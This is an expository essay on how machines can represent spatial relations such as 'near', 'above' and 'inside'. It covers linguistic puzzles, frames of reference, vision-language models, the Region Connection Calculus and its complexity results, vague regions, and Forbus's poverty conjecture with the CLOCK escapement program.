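# Can neural networks handle spatial relations such as "near", "above" and "inside"?

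## What "near", "above" and "inside" mean, and why they are hard to define

A spatial relation holds between things because of where they are: a cup is near a lamp, a picture hangs above a desk, a key lies inside a drawer. English expresses most such relations with prepositions. *Applying Computational Models of Spatial Prepositions to Visually Situated Dialog* (Kelleher and Costello) puts the number of spatial prepositions at more than eighty, excluding compounds such as "right next to". A computer has to interpret these words when someone tells a robot to put the laptop on the table, or asks a program which of several boxes is by the door. *Computational Models for Spatial Prepositions* (Platonov and Schubert, 2018) traces attempts to define them for a machine back to the late 1960s. The earliest attempts relied on geometry. Methods based on topology and logic followed in the 1990s, and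 more recently researchers turned to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a written definition. Researchers still disagree about whether, and in what sense, such networks can handle spatial relations.

In "the cup near the lamp", the cup is the target, the object being located, and the lamp is the landmark, the object that helps a listener find it. (Linguists also call them figure and ground, or trajector and relatum.) *Space in Language* (Fortis, 2010) describes the linguist Leonard Talmy's observation that the target tends to be smaller, easier to move and newer to the conversation, while the landmark tends to be larger, more permanent and already familiar.

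Spatial relations fall into three families. Topological relations concern contact and containment, as in "the coin is inside the purse". Projective relations concern direction, as in "the lamp is above the table". Proximity relations concern distance, as in "the bus stop is near the school". Kelleher and Costello class "near" as topological, but there is a good reason to keep it separate. A coin stays inside a closed purse when the purse is squashed or stretched, whereas stretching the street between the bus stop and the school eventually makes "near" false.

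### Why simple definitions fail

"In" looks like the easiest case. Richard-Bollans (2021), in *Modelling the Semantic Variability of Spatial Prepositions in Referring Expressions*, starts from the obvious definition, on which X is in Y to the extent that X lies in the interior of Y:

in(X, Y) ⇔ Located(X, Interior(Y))

The meaning of "in" then depends on how we define "interior". A bowl is open at the top, so its interior has to include some space that its material does not close off. One candidate is the convex hull, the shape a sheet of rubber would take if stretched tight around the object. But a table's convex hull includes the space between its legs, so a box under the table would count as in the table. Requiring Y to be a container rules out the table, but programs commonly approximate the interior with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangular box that encloses the object. A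 cube outside the bowl's hollow but within its bounding box can then count as more "in" the bowl than a cube sitting partly in the hollow.

Counting only the hollow where the food goes as the interior solves the problem with the cubes, but it fails on an example that Richard-Bollans takes from the psychologist Simon Garrod and colleagues. A pear rests on top of a heap of other pears, entirely above the rim, and people readily say it is in the bowl. In a second arrangement, the bowl geometrically encloses more of the pear, yet the same description sounds strange. A workable definition of "in" may still be possible, but each revision so far has concerned shape, and the pear example suggests that the meaning of "in" depends on more than shape.

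Defining "near" as "less than some fixed distance apart" fails for a different reason. Distance is symmetrical, so on that definition a house is near a bicycle whenever the bicycle is near the house. But in the 1980s the linguist Annette Herskovits pointed out that English speakers accept "the bicycle is near Mary's house" and find "Mary's house is near the bicycle" odd. The distance is the same in both sentences, but the second uses the bicycle as the landmark, and a bicycle makes a poor one.

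A logician could reply that the second sentence is true but a silly thing to say. On this view, the definition of "near" survives, and a separate theory explains which truths people bother to mention. That seems a fair reply, though a machine that talks to people would need both theories. It helps less with another of Herskovits's contrasts. A house on the shore can be "on the lake", but a truck parked on the same plot is not. Here the kind of object being located seems to affect what "on" can mean, which is a problem for anyone hoping to define the preposition once and then plug in the nouns.

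These cases are difficult for several separate reasons, which often occur together. One is vagueness. If you move a chair away from a wall one centimetre at a time, it doesn't stop being near the wall at any particular centimetre. People can still grade how well the word fits, and psychologists record these grades as a spatial template, a map of how acceptable the word is for each position of the target around the landmark.

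Whether one object is "near" another also depends on size, shape and type. Kelleher and Costello note that the region near a building is larger than the region near an apple. In Platonov and Schubert's example, a chair can be near a wall without being close to the wall's centre, because the relevant distance is to the wall's surface. Whether people will call two objects "near" each other can also depend on a third object. Kelleher and Costello describe a scene in which "the blue box is near the black box" sounds right until someone puts another box right beside the black one. The description then seems wrong, even though the first two boxes have not moved.

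One word can also have several senses, which linguists call polysemy. Platonov and Schubert list a book on a shelf, a picture on a wall, a fish on a hook and a fly on the ceiling, among others, and think it plausible that "on" first meant support by a more or less horizontal surface and was later extended to other cases. It is unclear how many senses "on" has, because the number depends on which meaning is treated as basic. Richard-Bollans compares a book on a table, a clock on a wall and a balloon on the ceiling. If "on" basically means "supported by", the book and the clock share a sense and only the balloon needs its own. If it basically means "above, touching and supported by", all three differ, so a program has to handle the balloon as a separate sense in either case.

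The use of spatial words also depends on what objects do. People are more willing to say an umbrella is "over" a man when it is keeping the rain off him. Direction words such as "above" also depend on the choice of axes, called the frame of reference.

### Left of the chair

A speaker looks north at a chair that faces the speaker, so its front points south. A ball lies on the floor west of the chair. Is the ball to the left of the chair?

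From where the speaker stands, the ball is to the left of the chair. But a chair also has its own left side, which is the left of a person sitting in it. This chair faces south, so its left is to the east and the ball is on its right. English allows "to the left of the chair" to be read either way, whereas "at the chair's left" refers to the chair's own left side.

Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, distinguishes three frames of reference. The viewer's frame (relative) involves a target, a landmark and a viewpoint. The landmark's own frame (intrinsic) involves only the target and the landmark, and it requires a landmark with recognisable sides, such as a chair or a car. The environment's frame (absolute) uses fixed bearings such as north and south. One way to tell them apart is to rotate parts of the scene by 180 degrees and check whether the old description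 of the ball still holds. The pattern below is Levinson's, as Fortis presents it, applied to this scene.

| Frame | Where the ball is | Speaker walks round to the far side | Chair turns on the spot | Ball and chair turn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's | left of the chair | no longer true | still true | no longer true |
| Landmark's own | at the chair's right | still true | no longer true | still true |
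| Environment's | west of the chair | still true | still true | no longer true |

No two rows match, so the ambiguity is more than a matter of wording. A system that has learnt "left" in one frame will give wrong answers in another once something turns.

"Above" mostly avoids the problem, because gravity supplies a vertical axis that is normally the same for speaker, chair and room. Horizontal directions have no such shared axis, and languages describe them in different ways. Levinson estimates that perhaps a third of all languages lack words for left and right in the familiar sense. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in the Mexican community of Tenejapa say that a bottle is "uphill" of a chair, meaning roughly south, even on flat ground. Levinson and colleagues had people memorise a row of toy animals, turned them through 180 degrees and asked them to rebuild the row at a second table.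 On at least four trials out of five, 95% of the Dutch participants kept the animals facing the same way relative to their own bodies, while 75% of the Tenejapans kept them facing the same compass direction. The groups were small, a few dozen people each, but other tasks produced the same pattern. Usage can differ even between two languages that both use the viewer's frame. In English, a cat in front of a tree is between the speaker and the tree; the corresponding sentence in Hausa, a West African language, puts it on the far side.

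The frame of reference also determines which inferences are valid. In the landmark's own frame, a cow can be on a man's right without the man being on the cow's left, because that depends on which way the cow is facing. Similarly, if A is to the right of B and B is to the right of C, we cannot infer where A is relative to C. Such inferences are valid in the viewer's frame as long as the viewpoint stays fixed, and Levinson finds that only the environment's frame supports them without restriction.

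### Symbols, numbers and grounding

There are broadly two ways to represent a relation like "inside" in a machine. One is to name the relation and write rules for it. The machine stores inside(key, box) and inside(box, van), along with the rule that if x is inside y and y is inside z, then x is inside z. It can then infer that the key is inside the van without any information about their sizes. A similar rule for "on" would cause problems. If a book is on a table and the table is on the floor, the rule implies that the book is on the floor, but Platonov and Schubert point out that people don't talk that way.

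The other way is to train a neural network. A network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its adjustable numbers (weights) start out more or less random. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples, the network may answer questions about "inside" quite well, even though nobody has written a rule for the word. The word's meaning may not be stored in any single part of the network.

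The main worry about the symbolic route is that the symbols might not be about anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) discusses his comparison to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every entry leads to further entries. Harnad proposed attaching a basic stock of symbols to categories drawn from the senses, then combining them to build the rest of the vocabulary. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that, on his view, a pure symbol system refers to nothing, while a pure network links names to objects but cannot combine them systematically, so he wanted the two to work together. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that sensory links of this kind do not solve even Harnad's original problem.

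That dispute is about what meaning ultimately is. Most tests of AI systems need only a weaker notion of grounding, in which a word is grounded for a system if the system's use of it depends on the scene and not only on other words. A program that answers "yes, the cup is on the table" because cups usually are on tables fails this test, even when it is right. *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers* observes that spatial prepositions relate to measurable features of a visible scene, which ought to make them easier to ground than most words. The distance from the bicycle to the house is easy to measure, but the examples above suggest that it is hard to know which measurements matter, and how much.

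Many of these networks are vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together. A typical VLM first cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A patch's colours don't show where in the image it came from, so the network adds a position code that marks its place in the grid. Without this code, the network would receive the patches without their arrangement, and a lamp above a table could look the same as a lamp below one. Later layers then pass information between patches. The text goes through a similar process, with words or pieces of words in place of patches.

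What happens next depends on the type of model. A contrastive encoder, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example, boils the whole image down to one vector u and the whole caption down to another vector v, and scores how well they match by the angle between them:

score(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A contrastive vision-language model (VLM) is trained to give images higher scores with their own captions and lower scores with other images' captions. It doesn't generate text, so to test it on "left of", an experimenter gives it one picture and two captions and checks which caption scores higher. "The cup left of the lamp" and "the lamp left of the cup" contain the same words, so to choose correctly the model has to track which object is in which role (researchers call this binding) and preserve that information in a single vector. A generative VLM converts the vectors for patches of the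 image into a form that a language model can process alongside words, adds the user's question, and writes an answer one piece of text at a time. The patches stay separately available while it writes, which should help with spatial questions. But the language model was trained on a lot of text about where things usually are, so it could answer many of these questions without using the picture.

### How far a skill carries

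A high score on a test of "inside" can mean very different things, depending on how far the test lies from the training examples. To generalise is to get right cases that were not in the training, and it helps to think of this as a ladder. Take a network that has learnt from pictures of balls inside and outside boxes:

1. New examples of the same kind. The pictures are new, but they still show balls and boxes like the earlier ones.
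2. New objects. A shoe is inside the box, and no training picture contained a shoe.
3. New shapes or layouts. The container has a winding or dented outline, or the pair sits in a part of the picture where no training pair ever sat.
4. New viewpoints. The question concerns the same scene from behind, or as someone across the room would see it.
5. Longer chains of relations. The key is in the purse, the purse is in the bag and the bag is in the car, though training never went beyond two links.

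The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a system can manage a higher rung while failing on a lower one. The rule for "inside" given earlier handles chains of any length, but it cannot manage even the first rung until someone or something has turned the picture into symbols.

Asking whether neural networks can handle spatial relations means asking how much of their meaning networks can capture, and whether learning from examples is enough. People have given four main answers to the question of what a machine needs. The first is that logic is enough, because a fixed set of named relations, with rules for inferring new ones from old, captures what matters about space without any coordinates. The second is that logic needs measurements to work on. Kelleher and Costello come close to this view when they say that qualitative frameworks cannot be applied to real data until a metric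 model has marked out which region counts as close. The third is that graded formulas are enough. These are numerical functions of quantities such as distance and angle, which researchers fit to people's judgements. Platonov and Schubert take a similar approach, and find purely qualitative methods too strict for ordinary language. The fourth is that learning is enough, and that a network with enough of the right examples will pick up "near", "above" and "inside" without anyone defining them.

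## The view that logic can express spatial relations

The case for logic rests on inferences like the one about the key, the box and the van, which need no measurements. Researchers call a set of named relations with rules for such inferences a qualitative calculus. *A Spatial Logic based on Regions and Connection* (Randell, Cui and Cohn, 1992) sets out the best-known example, the Region Connection Calculus (RCC). It covers contact and containment, and defines all its relations in terms of a single one.

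### Eight relations from one

RCC describes regions, not points. Cohn and Renz (2008), in *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*, give the reason: any physical object takes up a region, and a logician who wants points can still define them from regions. The one undefined relation is C(x, y), read as "x connects with y". On the usual interpretation it holds when x and y, boundaries included, share at least one point, so regions connect if they overlap and also if they merely touch. Bennett (1997), in *Logical Representations for Automated Reasoning about Spatial Relationships*, gives two axioms for it:

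C(x, x)

C(x, y) → C(y, x)

Every region connects with itself, and connection runs both ways. Three definitions follow, in which ∀z means "for every region z", ∃z means "there is a region z", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

x is part of y: P(x, y) ⇔ ∀z [C(z, x) → C(z, y)]

x overlaps y: O(x, y) ⇔ ∃z [P(z, x) ∧ P(z, y)]

x is a proper part of y: PP(x, y) ⇔ P(x, y) ∧ ¬P(y, x)

One region is part of another if everything that touches or overlaps the first also touches or overlaps the second. Kansas is part of the United States, for example, because nothing can touch or overlap Kansas without also touching or overlapping the United States. Two regions overlap if they share a part, and a proper part is any part other than the whole.

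From these definitions come the eight relations of RCC-8. The lower-case "i" marks an inverse, the same relation read from the other end.

| Relation of x to y | Definition | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| DC, disconnected | ¬C(x, y) | Two patches with a gap between them: Kansas and California |
| EC, externally connected | C(x, y) ∧ ¬O(x, y) | Two patches that share only an edge: Kansas and Nebraska |
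| PO, partial overlap | O(x, y) ∧ ¬P(x, y) ∧ ¬P(y, x) | Two patches that cross, each sticking out of the other: Colorado and the Rocky Mountains |
| EQ, equal | P(x, y) ∧ P(y, x) | One patch with two names: Kansas and the Sunflower State |
| TPP, tangential proper part | PP(x, y) ∧ ∃z [EC(z, x) ∧ EC(z, y)] | A patch inside another and touching its edge: California in the United States |
| NTPP, non-tangential proper part | PP(x, y) ∧ ¬∃z [EC(z, x) ∧ EC(z, y)] | A patch inside another and clear of its edge: Kansas in the United States |
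| TPPi | TPP(y, x) | A patch around another that reaches its edge: the United States and California |
| NTPPi | NTPP(y, x) | A patch with another well inside it: the United States and Kansas |

The region z in the definition of TPP touches both of the other regions from outside. Mexico touches both California and the United States this way, but no region does so for Kansas and the United States. Regions in RCC can have holes or consist of separate pieces, so the United States can be a single region even though Alaska and Hawaii are separate from the other states.

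A further axiom requires every region to have an NTPP, a smaller region strictly inside it, so no region is the smallest. A digital image breaks this axiom because nothing in it is smaller than a pixel. Cohn and Renz mention later versions of the theory that allow for such spaces.

Any two regions stand in exactly one of the eight relations. A separate line of work, which Cohn and Renz also describe, arrived at the same set, so the list is probably not arbitrary. For each region, this approach divides the plane into the region's interior, its boundary and everything outside. It then classifies a pair of regions by which of the nine intersections between the three parts for one region and the three for the other are empty. That gives 2⁹ = 512 conceivable patterns, but only eight can occur for regions of the plane that are in one piece and have no holes, and they correspond to the eight relations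 above.

### Inferring one relation from two others

The main tool for inference is composition. Given how x relates to z and how z relates to y, it gives the ways in which x can relate to y:

R ∘ S = {(x, y) | there is a z such that (x, z) ∈ R and (z, y) ∈ S}

In the examples that follow, the region of a box, bag or drawer includes the space it encloses. Suppose a key is strictly inside a box (NTPP) and the box is disconnected from a bag (DC). The key is part of the box, which means that anything connected with the key is also connected with the box. The bag is not connected with the box, so it is not connected with the key either. Therefore, NTPP ∘ DC = DC.

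Now suppose the key is strictly inside the box and the box is strictly inside a drawer. Whatever connects with the key connects with the box, and whatever connects with the box connects with the drawer, so the key is part of the drawer. If the key reached the drawer's edge, some region outside the drawer would touch both the drawer and the key. That region would also touch the box without overlapping it, so the key would reach the edge of the box, which it doesn't. Hence NTPP ∘ NTPP = NTPP. Neither argument depends on size or shape, so both apply equally to a seed in a plum in a crate.

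Often the answer is less definite. If the key is strictly inside the box and the box partly overlaps a patch of sunlight, the key may be in the light, out of it, or partly in it. Renz and Nebel (1998) give the full composition table in *On the Complexity of Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, and its entry for this case leaves five relations possible: DC, EC, PO, TPP and NTPP. The other three are excluded because the sunlight extends beyond the box and so cannot fit within the key. If a key and a coin are both strictly inside the same drawer, the table allows all eight relations. People faced with an open case like this seem to settle on one preferred arrangement, which Cohn and Renz suggest may be how they reason so quickly. A composition table instead lists every possible relation, which makes it cautious and sometimes uninformative.

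### Checking whether a description is possible

A description of a real scene usually involves many objects and some uncertainty about how they are related. RCC-8 represents this uncertainty with sets of relations. For example, {DC, NTPP} means that one of the two relations holds, but we don't know which. The eight basic relations give 2⁸ = 256 such sets. The standard question is whether a description is consistent, meaning that some arrangement of regions would make all of it true.

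Path consistency is the usual way to check. A program takes three objects i, j and k at a time and strikes out whatever the route through k excludes:

R(i, j) ← R(i, j) ∩ (R(i, k) ∘ R(k, j))

The program repeats this for every triple until nothing changes. Suppose the key is strictly inside the box (NTPP), and the box is either strictly inside the bag or disconnected from it (DC). Composition gives {DC, NTPP} for the key and the bag. If we then learn that the key is strictly inside the bag, the box and the bag must overlap because both contain the key. The program therefore removes DC, leaving the box strictly inside the bag. If the description also put the box strictly inside a drawer disconnected from the bag, the set of possible relations between the box and the bag would be empty, which means that the description contradicts itself.

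Checking triples of n objects takes time proportional to n³ at most, which is fast, but it can miss a contradiction that involves more objects. Renz and Nebel proved that the general problem is NP-complete, one of a large family of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a spatial one. The puzzle is to mark statements true or false so that each given group of three contains at least one true and one false statement. For every statement they introduce two regions, X and Y, and specify only that one is a proper part of the other. X inside Y stands for "true" and Y inside X for "false". They link the regions for each group so that three identical answers would put the first of three regions inside the second, the second inside the third, and the third inside the first, which is impossible. A program that could always decide quickly whether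 such regions exist could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

The difficulty comes from certain kinds of uncertainty about which relation holds. Renz and Nebel found a collection of 148 of the 256 sets for which path consistency never misses a contradiction, and they showed that adding any other set makes the problem NP-complete again. The collection includes all eight basic relations, so a description with no uncertainty is always easy to check. One of the sets left out is {TPP, TPPi}, which means that one region is inside the other and touches its edge, but it is not known which is inside which. Allowing partial overlap as a third possibility removes the difficulty, even though it adds uncertainty. Even for the general problem, Cohn and Renz report that programs built around such collections solved most of the hardest randomly generated cases very efficiently. However, no program can settle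 every question in the full theory, where a statement can be about all regions at once, because that theory is undecidable.

The RCC-8 composition table records weak composition, which lists every basic relation that holds in at least one case. Its entry for EC followed by EC includes EC, because if x touches z and z touches y, then x may touch y. But composing EC with EC, as defined above, does not yield every pair of externally connected regions. Cohn and Renz repeat a counterexample from the mathematician Ivo Düntsch. A flat doughnut and its hole touch, but no third region can touch both from outside, because anything that meets the rim of the hole from outside overlaps the doughnut.

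Weak composition never rules out something that can happen, so the inferences about keys and boxes are safe. But a relation that the table leaves open may be impossible for the particular regions at hand. *Weak Composition for Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Reasoning*, by Renz and Ligozat, examines when this causes the checking procedure to miss contradictions. The procedure is strictly called algebraic closure in this case, because it no longer uses true composition. The paper shows that, even with weak composition, the procedure is reliable for descriptions that leave no doubt about any relation, unless the constraints can implicitly split a basic relation into finer ones that exclude each other. In RCC-8 they cannot, so if one doughnut makes a description impossible, some other region can always be used instead.

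That reply is good enough for checking a story, but less adequate for a robot looking at an actual doughnut, which it can't exchange for another region. In 2008 Cohn and Renz still listed combining this kind of reasoning with objects whose regions are already known as one of the main challenges. We can also infer little from consistency about what the regions look like, and in principle they might be bizarre and scattered. But Schockaert and Li showed that any consistent RCC-8 description of 2n + 1 regions has a solution in n-dimensional space in which every region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. In three-dimensional space, that covers seven regions.

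### Above, beside and near

RCC-8 does not represent direction. Turning a room upside down changes none of its RCC-8 relations. A common way to add direction is to project each object onto an axis, like a shadow on a wall, and compare the resulting intervals. The computer scientist James Allen had already identified the thirteen possible relations between two intervals, though he was working with intervals of time. One interval can precede, meet, overlap, start, finish or fall during another; each of these six relations has an inverse; and the two intervals can be equal.

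In a picture of a lamp hanging over a table, the table's interval precedes the lamp's on the vertical axis, and the lamp's interval falls during the table's on the horizontal axis. One could then define "above" as higher on the vertical axis with some horizontal overlap. Composition works as before, one axis at a time. Suppose three shelves are arranged on a wall like stairs, each sticking out to the right of the one below. On the vertical axis, "precedes" followed by "precedes" gives "precedes", so the top shelf is higher than the bottom one. On the horizontal axis, "overlaps" followed by "overlaps" allows "precedes", "meets" or "overlaps". This is the right result, because the description leaves open whether the top shelf is directly over the bottom one. Gravity supplies the vertical axis, but to use "left" someone must first choose between the frames of reference that Levinson distinguished.

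Shadows can also make one region appear to contain another that lies outside it. Cohn and Renz show an example in which the smaller region's shadow falls within the larger region's on both axes. The same happens with an L-shaped sofa seen from above. A coffee table in the crook of the L is "during" the sofa both from left to right and from front to back, but it is not in the sofa. The method is reliable for rectangles aligned with the axes, and Cohn and Renz cite its use on the layout of text blocks on envelopes. Recording the RCC-8 relation as well, which for the sofa and table is "disconnected", would prevent the mistake, but it is hard to run two calculi together because facts in one restrict what is possible in the other and neither composition table includes those restrictions.

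Another option is to divide directions more finely. The STAR calculus uses several lines through each point and names the sectors between them. With more than two lines, the sector names carry enough information to construct a coordinate system, and Cohn and Renz conclude that the distinction between qualitative and quantitative then disappears. Contradictions also become harder to detect. Renz and Ligozat give a case with three lines and four points in which the sector names together fix the exact bearing of one point from another. Two sets of constraints that fix different bearings for the same two points contradict each other, but a program that checks only triples will miss this, even though composition in STAR is exact. Results like this make the older "poverty conjecture", that no purely qualitative way of reasoning about space is possible, somewhat more plausible.

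"Near" gets similar treatment. One framework that Cohn and Renz describe divides distance into ordered bands and adds facts about their widths, for instance that each band is wider than all the earlier ones combined. Suppose the bands are "close", "medium" and "far". If a cup is close to a lamp and the lamp is close to a book, the cup is at most two "close" widths from the book. Since the medium band is wider than the close one, the book cannot be far from the cup. The inference is sound and needs no measurements. But the framework doesn't specify where "close" ends, which is what most people would want to know about it. Someone has to supply the bands, which can differ by context.

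### Flowers in a vase

An obvious objection to RCC-8 is that it gets "in" wrong. Flowers in a vase are not part of the vase. If the vase's region is only the glass, the flowers are at best externally connected to it, as they would be if they were leaning against it from outside. The earlier examples avoided this problem only by counting the space inside a box as part of the box.

Randell and colleagues had a reply ready in their 1992 theory, and Bennett develops it. They add an operator, conv(x), for the convex hull of x, the stretched-rubber shape from the bowl example. With DR(x, y) for "x and y do not overlap", three kinds of containment follow:

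INSIDE(x, y) ⇔ DR(x, y) ∧ P(x, conv(y))

P-INSIDE(x, y) ⇔ DR(x, y) ∧ PO(x, conv(y))

OUTSIDE(x, y) ⇔ DR(x, conv(y))

A marble at the bottom of the vase is INSIDE it. Flowers with their stems in the vase and their heads above the rim are P-INSIDE, or partly inside, and flowers on the table beside it are OUTSIDE. Each of two objects can be inside, partly inside or outside the other, so DC and EC each split into nine cases. Adding the six relations that involve overlap gives 24. One of these cannot occur between finite regions, which leaves the 23 relations of a calculus called RCC-23.

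The inference about the key still holds after the change. One of Bennett's axioms is that if x is part of y, then conv(x) is part of conv(y), and he derives from the other axioms that taking the hull of a hull adds nothing. So if the box lies within the drawer's hull, the box's own hull does too, along with anything the box contains.

This seems to account for the flowers, but as an account of the English word "in" it has the problem that Richard-Bollans found with convex hulls. It counts a box under a table as INSIDE the table, and the pear on top of the heap, clear of the rim, as OUTSIDE the bowl. A defender can reply that RCC was never meant to be a dictionary, and that it supplies exact relations from which someone else may build a definition of "in", perhaps with support and function added. That is reasonable, but it gives up the hope of defining the word with the calculus alone. The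 operator also makes reasoning computationally hard. According to Cohn and Renz, checking descriptions that combine touching, proper parts and convexity is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of algebraic constraints on real numbers has a solution, so the operator brings back some of the arithmetic that the approach was meant to avoid.

### Where southern England ends

Another objection is that RCC regions have sharp edges, which many real regions lack. Southern England, for example, has no exact northern boundary, so a theory on which every town is either part of it or not seems to misdescribe it.

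Cohn and N. M. Gotts answered with the egg-yolk representation, which Cohn and Renz summarise. It describes a vague region by two ordinary ones. The yolk is what belongs to the region on any reasonable reading, and the egg is the yolk plus everything that might belong. Brighton is in the yolk of southern England, Manchester is outside the egg, and a town in the white is a borderline case that the calculus leaves undecided. Two vague regions can relate in many more ways than two sharp ones, because each region's yolk and egg both have their own relations to the other's yolk and egg. RCC-8 gives 252 possible relations between vague regions, which fall into 40 natural groups. The same methods of composition and checking still apply, since yolks and eggs are ordinary regions.

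The yolk has a sharp edge too, so one doubtful line has become two. Cohn and Gotts reduce this problem with a "crisper than" relation between regions, which lets a user say that one version of southern England is more precise than another without declaring either one true. This helps more with vague places than with vague relations, which Cohn and Renz treat as a separate problem. A chair and a wall both have clear edges, but "near" is still vague. One can still draw an egg around the wall, with a yolk where "near" plainly applies and a white where it might. Every position in the white then counts the same, although people find "near" steadily less fitting as the chair moves away.

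### From the scene to the symbols

Despite these limits, logic sets a standard for other approaches. If the facts given to an RCC-8 reasoner are true, everything it derives from them is also true, even for new objects and chains of inference of any length. The reasoner needs no training examples, and when it rejects a description, users can trace which facts conflict. Researchers now test language models on the same composition problems, but the models' conclusions aren't guaranteed to be true even when the facts are.

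The guarantee applies only once there are facts to reason from. Someone or something must look at the desk and record NTPP(key, box), and the calculus doesn't specify how to do this. In 2008 Cohn and Renz listed finding reliable ways to translate between measurements and symbols among the tasks still to be done, especially when the information comes from cameras and other sensors. Some of the basic relations are hard to determine from sensor data. A cup that touches a saucer is externally connected to it, and a cup a tiny distance above it is disconnected, so an error far too small for a camera to detect can change the symbol. EQ and TPP also depend on exact contact. Valid inference does not correct such errors. If a camera system records a key as inside a box when it is lying behind it, and the box is in the drawer, the reasoner will conclude that the key is in the drawer even if it is not.

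## The argument that space cannot be captured by qualitative symbols alone

A qualitative description can be true and still leave some spatial questions unanswered. Suppose a thin rod lies beside a drawer that measures 40 cm by 30 cm. RCC-8 can record that the rod is disconnected from the drawer, but this doesn't determine whether the rod will fit inside. Adding that the rod is longer than either side of the drawer doesn't determine it either. The diagonal is √(40² + 30²) = 50 cm, so a 45 cm rod fits if it lies at an angle and a 55 cm rod doesn't, though both match the description.

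We could add a comparison between the rod and the diagonal. But a coat hanger or a shoebox would need other comparisons, and whoever wrote the descriptions would have to foresee all of them. Forbus, Nielsen and Faltings (1991) argue in *Qualitative spatial reasoning* that this difficulty is general. Their poverty conjecture is that no purely qualitative, general-purpose representation of space or shape exists.

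"Purely qualitative" excludes real numbers and formulas that work on them. A list of the segments of an outline, each labelled only "concave", "convex" or "straight", would count as purely qualitative, and so would the statement that two gears mesh. *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, a later restatement by Forbus, also excludes fine-grained grids like the pixels of an image, because a program can take measurements from them. "General-purpose" means that one could describe each piece of a construction kit once, on its own, and then answer all sorts of questions about how the pieces fit together without looking at them again. The conjecture therefore allows for qualitative descriptions made for a particular task. Forbus admits that "purely qualitative" has no precise definition. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a defender can always object that a proposed counterexample has numbers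 hidden in it.

### A bump and a notch

The main example in the 1991 paper is the rolling problem, which is to determine whether one of two given objects can roll smoothly across the other. For instance, two wheels might turn against each other, rim to rim, without slipping. The first has a bump and the second has a notch of exactly the same shape, and they start with the bump in the notch.

If both wheels are 30 cm around, the bump meets the notch on every turn. If the second wheel is 36 cm around, the bump comes back after 30 cm of rolling, when the notch still has 6 cm to go, so the bump strikes the smooth part of the rim. A second wheel of 15 cm works, because the notch comes round exactly twice for each turn of the bump, but one of 20 cm fails. The description "the wheels touch, the bump fits the notch and the second wheel is smaller" is true of both the 15 cm wheel and the 20 cm wheel.

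A related problem is that "meshes with" cannot be chained like "inside". If gear A meshes with B and B with C, A may still not mesh with C. Forbus and colleagues describe a row of gears in which each has slightly smaller teeth than the next. Neighbouring gears have enough play to mesh, but in a long enough row the first and last do not. "Near" cannot be chained either, since each house in a long row is near the next but the first is not near the last.

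### Why quantities are easier than shapes

The conjecture was partly a response to the success of programs that could predict a good deal about physical systems from inequalities alone. If water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level rises, and if the level reaches the rim, the tank overflows. Forbus and colleagues attribute this success to the total order of numbers. Of any two different levels, one is higher, and if a is below b and b is below c, then a is below c. A few inequalities can therefore narrow down a quantity considerably.

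Shapes in two or three dimensions have no comparable order. The paper describes a small hypothetical vocabulary of "equal", "inside", "abut" (share a side) and "overlap", and examines what follows from each pair of relations. Only relations that impose some order, such as "inside", give much information. Combining "abut" with "overlap" gives almost none.

Contact adds a further difficulty, because an object can touch several others at once. A plank may be able to touch either wall of a corridor, but that doesn't settle whether it can touch both at the same time. A list of possible contacts between pairs is therefore not enough to predict how an object will move. Listing every possible combination of contacts in advance would require each object's description to mention all the others, so the description would no longer work for new objects.

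The other main argument comes from human behaviour. People draw diagrams or build models for all but the simplest spatial problems, even though drawing a diagram means choosing positions that the problem doesn't specify. Forbus and colleagues infer that people get something from diagrams that they don't get from verbal descriptions. That seems right, but it is weak evidence for the conjecture, because it suggests only that people manage without a purely qualitative representation, and one could still exist. Forbus also notes that people may use diagrams because their eyesight is so good that measuring takes less effort than inferring, though he thinks there is a deeper reason.

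### Numbers first, names second

The proposed remedy has two parts. The first, a metric diagram, combines numbers with symbols, such as a floor plan with labelled rooms and exact dimensions. The second, a place vocabulary, is a set of named regions and the connections between them. A program computes this vocabulary from the metric diagram for the task at hand.

In Forbus's example, a map that shows only which rooms connect may be enough for a household robot with empty hands, but not for one carrying a bicycle, because the bicycle won't fit through some doorways. If the map also includes doorway widths, the program can compute a new map of connections for the robot plus bicycle, then use the room names to plan a route. Getting a piano up a spiral staircase would require much more detail than minimum widths.

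The most ambitious test was CLOCK, a program that Nielsen and Faltings built to work out how a mechanical clock can behave. Its hardest part was the escapement, in which a spring drives a toothed wheel and a rocking piece attached to the pendulum (the pallets) alternately catches and releases the teeth. The program and its makers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. The researchers photographed the clock's parts, traced their outlines by hand as straight lines and circular arcs, and measured where each part sat. The result was the metric diagram.
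2. For each pair of parts that could touch, the program worked out which positions were possible together. Each part could only turn about a fixed axle, so two angles were enough to describe a pair, and every arrangement became a point on a flat chart. Some areas of the chart were blocked, because the parts would have to pass through each other. In others the parts were clear of each other, and along the border between the two they touched.
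3. The program divided the possible arrangements into places, such as a region with no contact, a stretch of border with one point of contact, or a corner where two stretches met. It recorded which places the parts could reach next by turning in each direction. This was the place vocabulary.
4. It then merged places that differed in unimportant ways and ignored very small places and gaps. The escapement went from more than 1,300 places to 58, and each pair of gears was left with just one.
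5. Finally, it added forces and motions, recording only their directions, and listed 462 possible states of the whole clock and the transitions between them.

Forbus and colleagues found a path through these states that matched a clockmaking encyclopedia's account of how an escapement ticks. Other paths showed realistic faults, such as gears spinning freely without the pallets to regulate them. But some paths were physically impossible. The program recorded only the direction of the recoil when the pallets struck the wheel, so the simulated clock could run backwards indefinitely.

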